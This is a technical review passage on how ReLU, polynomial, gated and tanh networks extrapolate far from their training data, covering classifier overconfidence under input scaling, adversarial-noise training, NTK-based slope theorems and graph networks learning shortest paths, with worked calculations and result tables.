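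Hein and colleagues note that a rejection rule, under which the classifier declines to answer when its confidence is low, fails for the same reason, since the confidence is not low far out along the ray. Ulmer and Cinà extended the argument to other measures of uncertainty and to ensembles, which average the probabilities from several networks. Under their conditions, the uncertainty settles at a fixed level as a feature grows, so an input a thousand times further away looks no more unusual. For an ensemble, that level need not be zero. If three of five networks become certain of class A and two of class B, the average probability of class A settles at 0.6.

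### The noise-scaling experiment

To test the theorem on real classifiers, Hein and colleagues trained networks on four standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes of objects). They used a small LeNet-type convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets, which are deeper and have skip connections, for the others. They trained all the networks for 100 epochs with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that by itself reduces overconfidence.

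The researchers started with images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor of at least 1 that brought the network's confidence on each image to 99.9%. They reported the median factor over 10,000 trials. They also clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, from 0 to 1, and counted how many the network still classified with more than 95% confidence.

| Normally trained network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
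|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on test images | 0.51% | 3.53% | 8.87% | 31.97% |
| Mean confidence on test images | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.949 | 0.751 |
| Mean confidence on unscaled, smoothed noise | 0.463 | 0.720 | 0.825 | 0.614 |
| Median factor for 99.9% confidence | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Above 95% confidence after clipping | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

MNIST noise images needed little scaling to produce high confidence. A uniform noise image of MNIST's size has a length of about 16, and the median factor of 1.5 takes it to about 24, which is still closer to the origin than an entirely white image, at 28. About a third of the scaled image's pixels exceed 1, so it is not a valid image, but it is only slightly outside the valid range. SVHN noise needed much more scaling. The median factor takes it to a length of about 900, while no valid image of that size is longer than 55.

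The factors do not follow the networks' accuracy. The SVHN network needed the largest factor even though it made fewer errors than either CIFAR network. The factors are not quite comparable across data sets, because reaching 99.9% confidence can require a larger gap between the two largest logits when there are more classes. With ten classes the required gap is between 6.9 and 9.1, depending on how the remaining probability is divided, and with a hundred classes it can be as large as 11.5.

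The search found the first point where the confidence reached 99.9%, which may lie in an early region that the ray later leaves. The result confirms that scaling produces extreme confidence, but it doesn't show that the confidence stayed high beyond that point or that the logits were already growing linearly. Showing either would have required measuring the logits at several larger factors.

At a factor of 28.1, clipping sets every pixel value above 0.036 to 1, so about 96% of the values in a clipped SVHN image are at the maximum. At the median factors for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the share is roughly 90%. These images are almost white, with scattered darker spots. The networks' confidence in them shows that overconfidence also occurs inside the pixel range, but it isn't evidence of linear growth because the clipped images no longer lie on a ray.

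### Training on adversarial noise

Hein and colleagues then tried to remove the overconfidence through training. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images. Half of these are training images with shuffled pixels and half are uniform noise, and all of them are smoothed and then restored to full contrast. The loss is the usual cross-entropy for real images and the logarithm of the largest class probability for noise images. This second loss is lowest when all classes have the same probability.

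CEDA reduced mean confidence on the noise images to 0.100 with ten classes and 0.010 with a hundred, exactly what equal probabilities give. But except on MNIST, a search that could change each pixel value of a noise image by up to 0.3 still found inputs with high confidence. Mean confidence on these inputs was 0.946 for SVHN and 0.985 for both CIFAR networks.

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) adds this search to the training. For each noise image, it takes 40 small steps in directions that raise the network's highest class probability, keeping each pixel within 0.3 of its original value. It then trains the network to give equal probability to every class on the resulting image. The final test used a stronger search, with 200 steps.

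| Network trained with ACET | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on test images | 0.66% | 3.52% | 8.44% | 32.24% |
| Mean confidence after a search near noise | 0.162 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.013 |
| Median factor for 99.9% confidence | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Above 95% confidence after clipping | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The same search raised the normally trained networks' mean confidence to 1.000 on all four data sets, so ACET succeeded near the noise used in training. It did so with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit for unfamiliar photographs was uneven. The SVHN network's mean confidence on CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.732 to 0.435, while the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 0.764.

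The results varied just as much far from the origin. ACET multiplied the median scaling factor by 5.6 for CIFAR-10 and by 1.8 for SVHN, but left it unchanged for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 therefore gives the fairest comparison of the clipped images, because clipping affected the images for normal training and ACET to a similar extent. Of these clipped images, 99.8% had a confidence above 95% with normal training, and none did with ACET. ACET can evidently correct a network's overconfidence inside the pixel range without increasing the scaling factor at which the network becomes overconfident outside it.

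The MNIST factor needs a more cautious reading. If a gap of about 9 appears only after scaling by 3 × 10¹⁵, the slopes of the classes must be almost identical, so the network comes very close to the constant regions that Hein and colleagues thought hard to imagine. The crossing might not reflect a learned slope at all, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are about 270 million apart, and rounding errors in the hidden layers could easily produce a gap of 9. The 0.0% after clipping is also less informative than it looks. Such a factor turns practically every pixel into 1 after clipping, so at least half of the 10,000 clipped images were virtually the same white square.

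ACET postpones the growth by flattening the logits around noise images. If the difference between the two steepest slopes becomes a thousand times smaller, the distance needed to produce a given gap becomes roughly a thousand times larger. But the noise images all lie in or near the pixel range, so the loss does not directly constrain the outermost regions. The network is still piecewise affine after training, so the theorem still applies. The network could avoid the growth only if the steepest classes had exactly equal slopes in every unbounded region, and Hein and colleagues knew of no way to enforce this during training.

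Hein described the limitation in CVPR Daily: "asymptotically the problem of overconfident predictions persists". He and his co-authors concluded that only a different architecture could solve it. In the same paper, they proved that networks of radial basis functions, whose units respond only near particular points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig later kept the ReLU architecture but replaced its single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights.

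## ReLU networks fitted to simple functions and tested outside the training range

The theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't give the distance at which a ReLU network becomes linear or the slope it then has. Keyulu Xu and colleagues investigated both in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They trained networks on simple functions, so the correct output was known at any distance from the training data. These were regression networks with a single output, trained to minimise squared error, rather than classifiers. But each logit of a ReLU classifier is the same kind of function of the input, though training with cross-entropy may give it a different slope.

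### Straight lines just outside the training data

Xu and colleagues used five kinds of target function. Along a ray, all of them except the cosine reduce to a power of the distance t:

| Target | Formula | Along a ray | Did ReLU networks extrapolate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | xᵀAx, with a random matrix A | proportional to t² | No |
| Cosine | sum of cos(2πx_i) | oscillates | No |
| Square root | sum of √x_i | proportional to √t | No |
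| L1 norm | sum of \|x_i\| | proportional to t | With suitable training settings |
| Linear | β·x | proportional to t | Yes, if the data covered all directions |

For the first four targets, the inputs had 1, 2 or 8 coordinates. The training inputs came from a cube or sphere around the origin that extended to 0.5 or 1, and the test inputs extended to 2, 5 or 10. The networks had two or four layers of 64 to 512 units and learned from 20,000 examples. They fitted the targets well inside the training range, but their predictions became straight lines outside it.

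To measure how straight these lines were, Xu and colleagues tested more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, with 5,000 random directions for each. Along each direction, they took about 100 predictions, starting at the edge of the training data and continuing for ten times its range, and fitted a straight line to them. R-squared, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is 1 if the predictions lie exactly on the line. They write in the main text that R-squared was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they report that this was true of more than 96% of the fits.

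This threshold is high enough to rule out the curved targets. A straight line fitted between t = 1 and t = 11, the distances tested for a sphere of radius 1, has an R-squared of about 0.955 for t² and about 0.98 for √t. The measure is less sensitive to a bend right next to the training data, because a short curve hardly affects a fit over a much longer distance, so the networks' outputs may have curved a little just outside the data before they straightened.

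The L1 norm is nonlinear overall but linear along every ray from the origin, so a ReLU network can in principle extrapolate it correctly. Some of the trained networks did, while others with different settings failed. *Exactness at Inference* distinguishes two conditions for success. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the training data must contain every corner of the target. The function |x| has one corner, at zero, and a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero extrapolated it with almost no error. A network could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that covered only three of them would provide no information about the other forty-seven.

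### Why the slope settles

Xu and colleagues proved a theorem about infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the regime that the NTK describes. Take any direction v and compare the outputs at tv and (t + h)v. The slope between these points,

(f((t + h)v) − f(tv)) / h

approaches a constant β_v as t grows, and the error is at most of order 1/t. The constant depends on the training data and the direction.

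The reason lies in the kernel. Write x̂ for the input x with an extra coordinate of 1, which represents the biases. For this network, the NTK is an average over random hidden units, and working out the average gives, up to a constant factor,

K(x, x′) = |x̂| |x̂′| · [2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ] / (2π)

where θ is the angle between x̂ and x̂′. Along a ray, the length of x̂ is √(t² + 1), which is very nearly t when t is large. The angle between x̂ and each training point approaches a fixed value, because the extra coordinate of 1 becomes negligible next to t. Each similarity K(tv, x_i) therefore approaches a straight line in t. The trained network's expected output is a weighted sum of these similarities with fixed weights, so it approaches a straight line too.

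The rate of 1/t comes from the hidden units. A unit with weights w and bias b is active at the input tv if w·v + b/t is positive. As t grows, b/t approaches zero, and eventually only the sign of w·v matters. At distance t, the share of random units that have not reached their final state is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. Xu and colleagues used this share to bound the remaining error in the slope.

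A made-up case with a single training point, x = 0 with target 1, shows the process in full. The formula gives

f(t) = (t + 2π − 2 arctan t) / (2π)

for positive t. The output is 1 at the training point, 2.12 at t = 10 and 16.4 at t = 100, although the network has never seen a target other than 1. Its slope approaches 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The slope is 2% below this limit at t = 10 and 0.02% below it at t = 100, so the error shrinks like 1/t², faster than the theorem guarantees. The same is true of any fixed training set, because the contributions of order 1/t cancel. The theorem's rate is an upper bound.

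A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so an input moving away from the data in a straight line must end up in one of them. This argument fails for an infinitely wide network, which can have infinitely many regions, but the theorem's kernel argument still works. The theorem also limits how far outside its data a trained network can keep bending, which counting regions does not. *Exactness at Inference* points out that the theorem describes what gradient descent finds, while the regions describe what the architecture can represent.

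The evidence that the network straightens rapidly outside the training range comes from the experiment, in which that range was 0.5 or 1. The theorem does not establish that the network straightens close to the data, because it leaves the constant in front of 1/t unspecified. The distance t is also relative to the 1 that represents the biases, rather than to the training range. If all training inputs lie within 0.01 of the origin, a point at t = 1 is a hundred times further out, yet a quarter of the hidden units have not yet reached their final state.

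### What determines the slope

In the kernel regime, every training point contributes to the final slope by an amount that depends on its weight a_i, its length and its angle to the ray.

Networks that fit the same points can have different slopes outside the training range. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D is Nearest Neighbor Curvature*, studied ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, plus a separate linear term. Among all such networks that pass exactly through the training points, he described those with the smallest sum of squared weights, not counting the biases or the linear term. Beyond each end of the data, these networks continue the straight line through the last two points.

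A training set with only two inputs, −1 and 1, shows the difference. The table gives the final slope as x increases, calculated from the kernel formula and from Hanin's theorem.

| Network | Targets −1 and 1 | Targets 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide, with biases | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Infinitely wide, without biases | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest weights that fit the points | 1 | 0 |

When the targets are equal, only the network with the smallest weights produces a flat line. The infinitely wide networks rise on both sides, and without biases the output is exactly |x|. The output can therefore grow far from the data even when the data have no trend.

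Hanin also proved that the slope of a smallest-weights network never exceeds the steepest slope of the function that generated the data. This limits the slope when the data are clean, but noise in the last two points can change it substantially. If the last two samples of x² are at 2.9 and 3, the line through them has a slope of 5.9. Raising the final target from 9 to 9.5 increases the slope to 10.9, and the effect grows as the points get closer together. Hanin did not prove that gradient descent finds these networks, but he considers it plausible when a penalty on large weights fades to zero during training. He also notes that earlier work arrived at the same set of networks by studying gradient descent with random noise added to the targets.

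### More data moves the breakpoints

For a smooth target such as x², the network's slope outside the training range depends on how well it fits the target near the edge of that range. *Exactness at Inference* fitted ReLU networks with 12 hidden units to x² between −3 and 3, using 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced points. Each hidden unit can add at most one breakpoint, a place where the slope changes, so each network has at most 12. The count below includes only breakpoints with a slope change greater than 0.05.

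| Training points | 5 | 10 | 25 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakpoints in use | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The error fell from 0.399 with the smallest training set to 0.052 with the largest, although the fitted network had only two more breakpoints. Most of the improvement came from placing the breakpoints better. The architecture fixed their maximum number regardless of the amount of data.

Wider networks can have more breakpoints, and halving the length of every linear piece reduces the smallest achievable error to a quarter. Training did not reach that minimum in 24 networks of eight widths, also fitted to x². Their largest errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times that of the best function with the same number of equal-length linear pieces.

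Adding data or breakpoints inside the training range would not make the network curve outside it. If the last linear piece matches x² at both of its ends, 3 − h and 3, its slope is 6 − h. With 13 equal pieces the slope is 5.54, and as the number of pieces grows it approaches 6, the slope of x² at x = 3. With a slope of 6, the network would continue as 6x − 9, giving 27 at x = 6, where x² is 36, and 1,191 at x = 200, where x² is 40,000. The GELU network from the same paper, described earlier, had measured slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the target's slopes of 6 and −6 at the edges of the training range.

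### Training data that cover all directions

A straight-line extrapolation matches a linear target if its slope is correct. Xu and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can learn a linear function of d inputs exactly, at every distance, from 2d examples, provided they are d perpendicular vectors and their opposites. In one dimension, −1 and 1 are enough.

The kernel formula gives a short proof. Without biases, x̂ is simply x. If the angle between x and a training point e is θ, the angle between x and −e is π − θ. Subtracting the two similarities cancels everything except

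K(x, e) − K(x, −e) = x·e

which is a linear function of x. Giving opposite weights to e and −e for each of the d directions therefore reproduces any linear target, and because the kernel solution is unique, the trained network must be that function. Xu and colleagues checked the result by solving the kernel formula numerically on 100 randomly rotated training sets. The test errors were zero up to the computer's rounding precision.

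Their proof also uses the kernel without biases. With biases, the extra coordinate is 1 for both e and −e, so the two extended vectors are no longer opposite and the cancellation is incomplete. This is why the network with biases in the table above has a slope of 0.59 for targets −1 and 1 instead of the correct slope of 1.

Ordinary linear regression needs only d independent examples to recover a linear function of d inputs. A ReLU network needs more because it can have different slopes on opposite sides of the origin. For example, an infinitely wide network without biases, trained only on x = 1 with target 1, outputs x for every positive input and 0 for every negative one. If the true function is y = x, the network fits its single example perfectly but is wrong for every negative input.

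Carefully chosen examples are rare in practice, so Xu and colleagues proved a second result for random ones. If the training distribution includes a connected set that every ray from the origin passes through, such as a sphere or cube around the origin, the network converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows. The proof divides the examples into groups of 2d and shows that one group eventually comes close to the ideal set. It gives no useful estimate of how many examples are enough, because the chance that any one group comes close may be tiny when d is large.

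Experiments suggest that ordinary networks can extrapolate linear functions from realistic amounts of data. Xu and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 examples of linear functions with 1, 2 or 32 inputs. The training inputs extended to 5 or 10 and the test inputs to 20 or 50. When the training data covered all directions, the errors were small over a wide range of training settings. The errors were much larger, and the networks often failed to extrapolate, when the researchers removed some directions by fixing the first coordinate at 0.1 or by restricting one or more coordinates to only positive or only negative values.

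The failure on the fixed coordinate is easier to explain. If the coordinate is always 0.1 in training and its true coefficient is 5, it adds 0.5 to every target, and the network can fit the data equally well by treating that 0.5 as a constant. At a test value of 20, the correct contribution is 100. Xu and colleagues compare this to spurious correlations in photographs, where camels may appear only in deserts and the data contain no camels against other backgrounds.

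Raw images violate the condition because no pixel value is negative, so even a training set of all possible images would leave out every direction in which some pixel is negative. Subtracting the average image, a common preprocessing step, allows negative values, but real photographs still cover very few of the possible directions. In the remaining directions, the slopes of the logits depend on the architecture and training method as well as the data.

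### Training data far from the origin

The theorem on straight lines assumes the training data stay fixed while the test point moves away. Kim analysed the same kind of infinitely wide network but moved the training data infinitely far in one direction, and derived the quadratic function mentioned earlier, which applies near the origin.

Such distant training points all appear to lie in the same direction from the origin. Whether a hidden unit is active on them depends only on that direction, so it is active on all of them or none. The similarities between training points also become nearly equal, and the kernel matrix K(X,X) no longer has an inverse. Kim added a small positive number to its diagonal to make it invertible, then let that number shrink to zero. He concluded that the second derivative of the output at the origin can be non-zero, while all higher derivatives are zero.

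A calculation with one input supports the first half of this conclusion but not the second. If the training data lie far to the left, the kernel formula makes the output near the origin proportional to

1 − πx + 2x arctan x = 1 − πx + 2x² − (2/3)x⁴ + …

The output has a fourth-order term as well as the quadratic one. Kim differentiates the coefficients of the hidden units with respect to the bias, but leaves out the bell-shaped distribution of the biases, which also has non-zero derivatives. The output is therefore only approximately quadratic near the origin.

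Further away, the same expression becomes linear on the side of the data and levels off on the other side, in agreement with Xu and colleagues. The quadratic term describes a bend near the origin, and the network does not grow quadratically far from it. Kim's paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how visible the bend would be in a network of ordinary width. Centering the inputs at zero, as practitioners often do, avoids having all the data on one side of the origin.

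### Graph neural networks

Some ReLU networks do extrapolate on tasks that are far from linear. Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why graph neural networks, which process nodes connected by edges, can work on graphs much larger than those they were trained on. Such a network stores a few numbers for each node. In each round, it uses a small ReLU network to process the numbers of a node and its neighbours, then combines the results, usually by adding them, into the node's new numbers.

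One of their test tasks was to find the maximum degree, the number of neighbours of the best-connected node. Suppose all nodes start with the same number and the network runs for one round. Every neighbour then contributes the same amount c, so a node with k neighbours receives kc. If the network also adds up the results for all nodes, its last layers receive only c times the sum of all degrees. That sum is 6 for a graph of four nodes in a row and also for a graph of a central node with three neighbours. The network therefore gives the same answer for both, however long it trains, although their maximum degrees are 2 and 3.

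If the network takes the maximum over the nodes instead, its last layers receive c times the correct answer and only need to learn to divide by c, a linear function that ReLU networks can extrapolate. The loss of information in the sum is a better explanation for the failure of sums than the one Xu and colleagues give, which is that the maximum is not a composition of piecewise linear functions. Their claim is incorrect for a fixed number of inputs, since max(a, b) equals b + max(0, a − b), which a ReLU network can compute exactly.

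The training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes and the test graphs 50 to 100. Networks that took the maximum extrapolated well after training on trees or varied random graphs, and less well after training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node had four neighbours. A network that always outputs 4 fits the four-neighbour training data perfectly. Xu and colleagues proved a matching condition for a simplified network, requiring the training graphs to vary enough in their largest and smallest degrees and in the number of nodes that have them.

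Their second task was to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes. A standard method, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, repeatedly updates the distance d(u) from the starting node to each node u:

new d(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [d(v) + length of the edge from v to u]

To compute shortest paths, a graph network that takes the minimum over neighbours has to learn only to add each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge. Xu and colleagues trained on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths from 1 to 5, and tested on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with edge lengths up to 10. Networks with a built-in minimum had much smaller errors than networks that summed over neighbours. The shortest path length still grows linearly, because making every edge ten times as long makes the shortest path ten times as long. The built-in minimum helps the network find the right piecewise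 linear function, but doesn't change its growth exponent.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, turned this into a guarantee for graphs of any size. Their loss is the usual prediction error plus a penalty for each non-zero parameter. They proved that if a network with a built-in minimum operation comes close enough to the lowest possible loss on a small set of specific training graphs, it must carry out the Bellman-Ford updates almost exactly. Its relative error on any other graph is at most proportional to how far its loss is above the lowest possible value. A network with fewer non-zero parameters than Bellman-Ford needs would fail on at least one training graph, and one with more would have a higher penalty.

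The proof does not show that training reaches such a low loss, so Nerem and colleagues tested this with a network that performs two updates. They penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead of the count of non-zero parameters, which gradient descent cannot easily reduce. They applied the trained network either once, to perform two updates, or three times in a row, to perform six. The table shows the average relative error on random graphs.

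| | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two updates, no penalty | 2.02% | 2.42% | 1.83% |
| Two updates, with penalty | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.35% |
| Six updates, no penalty | 6.17% | 8.81% | 9.51% |
| Six updates, with penalty | 0.22% | 0.29% | 0.41% |

Graph size made little difference to the error after two updates, even without the penalty. The two networks differed more when the update was repeated. Small errors in the learned addition accumulated without the penalty, raising the error to between three and five times its original size, while the error with the penalty stayed below half a percent.

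## Networks with squaring, multiplying, saturating or local units

The logits of a ReLU network grow at most linearly with the size of the input, however many layers the network has. With squaring units, each added layer makes the growth steeper. Tanh, cosine and bump-shaped units keep the logits within fixed limits at any depth.

### Squaring units

Each layer of squaring units doubles the degree of the polynomial, so L such layers can reach degree 2^L.

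A network with one unit per layer, weights of 1 and biases of 1, −1 and 0 shows the case L = 3:

x → (x + 1)² → ((x + 1)² − 1)² → x⁴(x + 2)⁴

The growth exponent of the final output is 7.72 between x = 10 and x = 100, and 7.97 between x = 100 and x = 1000. Doubling a large input multiplies the output by about 256, whereas it doubles the output of a ReLU network. Without biases, five squaring layers would turn an input of 16 into 16³², or 2¹²⁸, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

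The degree can also be lower than 2^L because terms can cancel. For example, (x + 1)² − (x − 1)² = 4x, so two squaring units can pass on a value changed only in scale. A deep squaring network with biases can therefore represent a quadratic function exactly, but training may not find the necessary weights.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* tested networks with squaring units on quadratic functions of 1 or 8 inputs. Each input lay between −1 and 1 in training and between −5 and 5 in the test. Two-layer networks, which square once, extrapolated well, but four-layer networks, which square three times, did not. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the higher degree of the polynomials that the deeper networks compute.

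An error that is tiny on the training data can become large far outside it. If a four-layer network trained to compute x² on inputs between −1 and 1 learns x² + 0.001x⁸ instead, its error is at most 0.001 in that range. At x = 5, the correct answer is 25 and the error is about 391. A two-layer network cannot make this mistake because its output has no term above degree 2.

Another, simpler explanation may be that the tested networks had no biases, as in the formula that Xu and colleagues give. Without biases, a four-layer network with one input could output only multiples of x⁸, and could not have fitted x² even inside the training range.

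### Are ordinary networks polynomials?

Cheng, Matloff and colleagues (2019), in *Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets*, argued that ordinary networks are essentially polynomials whose degree rises from layer to layer. They started from squaring units, with degrees 2, 4 and 8, and extended the argument to tanh and ReLU. (A footnote gives the degree as that of the activation function times the number of layers. For three squaring layers that would be 6, which contradicts their own example.)

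They reasoned that a ReLU network computes piecewise polynomials "of higher and higher degree" because each unit is a piecewise polynomial, but depth increases the number of pieces without raising their degree. Degrees multiply when one layer feeds into the next, and each ReLU piece has degree 1, so three layers give 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The claim would hold for squared ReLU units, whose pieces have degree 2.

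The argument for tanh has two parts. One is that software often computes tanh from its Taylor series, which would make the network an exact polynomial. The series begins

tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − 17z⁷/315 + …

and converges only when z is between about −1.57 and 1.57. At z = 3, the first three terms add up to 26.4 and the first four to −91.6, while the true value is 0.995. Software that returns correct values for large inputs must therefore do something else there.

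The other part relies on the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, by which a polynomial can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a bounded range. Cheng and colleagues point out that real data are nearly always bounded, since "No human is 200 years old". This is a reasonable defence for predictions within that range, but the theorem does not apply outside it. Every non-constant polynomial eventually grows without limit, while tanh stays between -1 and 1, so any polynomial approximation of tanh fails far enough out.

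Their experiments do not test extrapolation either. They compared the accuracy of polynomials and networks on random splits of the same data sets. They also predicted that the outputs of a layer would become more redundant with depth, as the terms of a high-degree polynomial do, and measured this with the variance inflation factor. An output's factor is large when the other outputs of its layer nearly determine it. In a digit classifier with 128 units per hidden layer, the average factor rose from 4.4 in the first layer to 46.8 in the second and 5 × 10¹³ in the last. The last figure is weak evidence if that layer outputs probabilities, as is usual, because ten probabilities add up to 1 and so any nine determine the tenth.

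### Polynomial networks

Some networks do have a polynomial degree that their designers choose. They multiply the outputs of layers together, number by number, an operation called the Hadamard product. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, studied a version in which each layer reads the original input again:

y₁ = ReLU(W₁x)

yₙ = ReLU(Wₙx) ∗ yₙ₋₁, for n = 2, …, N

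The output is a weighted sum of the numbers in y_N. Each is a product of N factors, and every factor doubles when the input doubles, so the output is multiplied by 2^N. Along a ray this gives

f(tv) = t^N · f(v)

The growth exponent is N unless f(v) is zero. Each further layer adds 1 to the degree here, whereas each squaring layer doubles it, because the layers are connected differently. Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of such networks, *Hadamard product in deep learning*, that N polynomial layers of degree 2 reach degree 2^N if each takes the previous layer's output as its input.

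Wu and colleagues proved their theorem for infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, where the trained function follows from the neural tangent kernel. For this architecture the kernel is, up to a constant factor,

K(x, x′) = N·(x·x′)·κ₁·κ₂^(N−1) + κ₂^N

Here κ₁ is the share of random hidden units that are active on both inputs, and κ₂ is the average product of their outputs. Doubling x leaves κ₁ unchanged and doubles κ₂, so both terms grow by a factor of 2^N. The trained output is a weighted sum of these similarities, so it grows by the same factor. The theorem states that the degree is at most N. Chrysos and colleagues restate the theorem in their survey and add that it also holds without the ReLU, when the network is a polynomial.

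The architecture alone determines the exponent, at any width and for any weights. The kernel adds the coefficient f(v), which depends on the training data, but this part of the theory requires very wide networks. For degree 3 and a 95% probability, the convergence proof of Wu and colleagues gives a sufficient width of about 2.6 million units, while their image experiments used 256.

The formula also has no biases, so its output at x = 0 is always 0. Wu and colleagues fitted x³ + x² − 10x + 5, which equals 5 at x = 0. Beyond the training range, a network with products followed the curve fairly closely, while an ordinary network continued in a straight line. The network with products presumably had some source of constant terms that the theorem leaves out. With such terms, the highest possible degree is still N, but lower-degree terms also affect the output at moderate distances.

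In another experiment the target was cos(2x), and the output of the network with products again curved outside the training range. This doesn't show that the network extrapolates successfully at large distances, because the cosine stays between −1 and 1, while a polynomial that curves eventually leaves that range for good.

### The right degree with the wrong coefficient

According to a theorem by Wu and colleagues, a degree-2 network of infinite width learns any quadratic function xᵀβx exactly, at every distance, if the training set contains d perpendicular unit vectors and their opposites. They modelled the theorem on Xu and colleagues' result for linear functions, described earlier.

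The condition is sufficient for one input but not for two or more. With two inputs, the training points could be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The functions x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂ both equal 1 at all four points, so no training method could tell from these examples which function is correct. The examples don't determine the coefficient of x₁x₂ because that term is zero whenever either input is zero.

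Solving the kernel formula for this case gives a trained network output of 0.85t² along the diagonal between the two axes, while the two candidate functions give t² and 1.5t². The output grows with the correct exponent, but it is wrong by a fixed percentage at every distance, so the absolute error grows quadratically.

A larger training set can supply the missing information. Wu and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 examples of x₁² + x₂². The network with products extrapolated well when the examples covered all directions but failed when both inputs were always positive. This fits the homogeneity argument, because if a network satisfies f(tv) = t²f(v), its values on a circle around the origin determine its values everywhere.

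### Scaled images

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues tested image classifiers on inputs that move outwards along rays. They darkened the MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images so that pixel values in training ran only from 0 to 0.1, then tested the networks on brighter versions, up to the full range from 0 to 1. Networks with and without products were about equally accurate at the training brightness, but those with products were more accurate on brighter images.

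Accuracy is a poor guide to the logits in this test. In a degree-3 network without biases, making an image ten times brighter multiplies every logit by 1,000. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. But a gap of 0.01 between two classes' logits grows to 10, which raises the confidence from 0.502 to 0.99995. Wu and colleagues did not report confidence, so the network that was more accurate on bright images could also have been far more overconfident in its mistakes.

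Multiplication helped less on a visual analogy task, in which the network had to choose the image that completes "A is to B as C is to D". Wu and colleagues multiplied the values in the test data by up to 6 and averaged the results of eight runs.

| Scale relative to training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without products | 99.5% | 76.2% | 55.5% | 46.3% | 42.6% | 40.4% |
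| Accuracy with products | 99.7% | 73.7% | 57.5% | 49.0% | 45.3% | 42.9% |

Both networks lost more than half of their accuracy. Adding the products lowered accuracy slightly at twice the training scale and raised it by two to three percentage points at larger scales.

### Gated units

Many language models contain simpler products. A gated linear unit (GLU) multiplies one weighted sum of its inputs by a gate, the sigmoid of another weighted sum. The sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) lies between 0 and 1, so the gate sets the fraction of the first sum that passes through. SwiGLU replaces the sigmoid with the Swish function, z·s(z), which is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z. Chrysos and colleagues note that the language model Llama uses a variant of such multiplicative activation functions.

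Without biases, the two weighted sums along the ray *tv* are *at* and *bt* for some constants *a* and *b*.

| Unit | Output along the ray | Far out, if b > 0 | Far out, if b < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | at · s(bt) | at | approaches 0 |
| SwiGLU | at · bt · s(bt) | abt² | approaches 0 |

With a = b = 1, the SwiGLU output is 0.73 at t = 1, 3.52 at t = 2 and almost exactly 100 at t = 10. The growth is quadratic because both factors keep growing. The GLU output grows linearly because only one factor keeps growing, while the gate cannot exceed 1. The gates of an LSTM, a network for sequences that stores information from one step to the next, are also sigmoids, so they do not raise the degree of growth either.

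A layer contains many such units, and for random weights about half the gates are open in any given direction. The layer's output grows like t² times the weighted sum of ab over the open units, so it is quadratic unless that sum is zero. In the opposite direction the other gates are open, so the t² coefficient is different and may have a different sign.

Stacking L SwiGLU layers can make the logits grow as a polynomial of degree 2^L in the size of the input, as with squaring units. In an unnormalised network with three SwiGLU layers, doubling a large input could multiply the logits by 256. Language models usually normalise the input to each such layer, which prevents this growth.

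Transformers use self-attention to combine information from different positions in a text or image. Some replacements for it produce outputs that grow even faster per layer as the input is scaled up. Chrysos and colleagues describe one that omits the softmax and multiplies three copies of the input together, so doubling the input multiplies the output by 8.

### Tanh and sigmoid units

If the logits are weighted sums of tanh units, which stay between −1 and 1, the gap between two classes' logits is limited no matter how far the input is from the training data. The gap can be at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights, plus the difference between their biases. For 100 units whose weights differ by 0.2 between the classes, and equal biases, the limit is 20.

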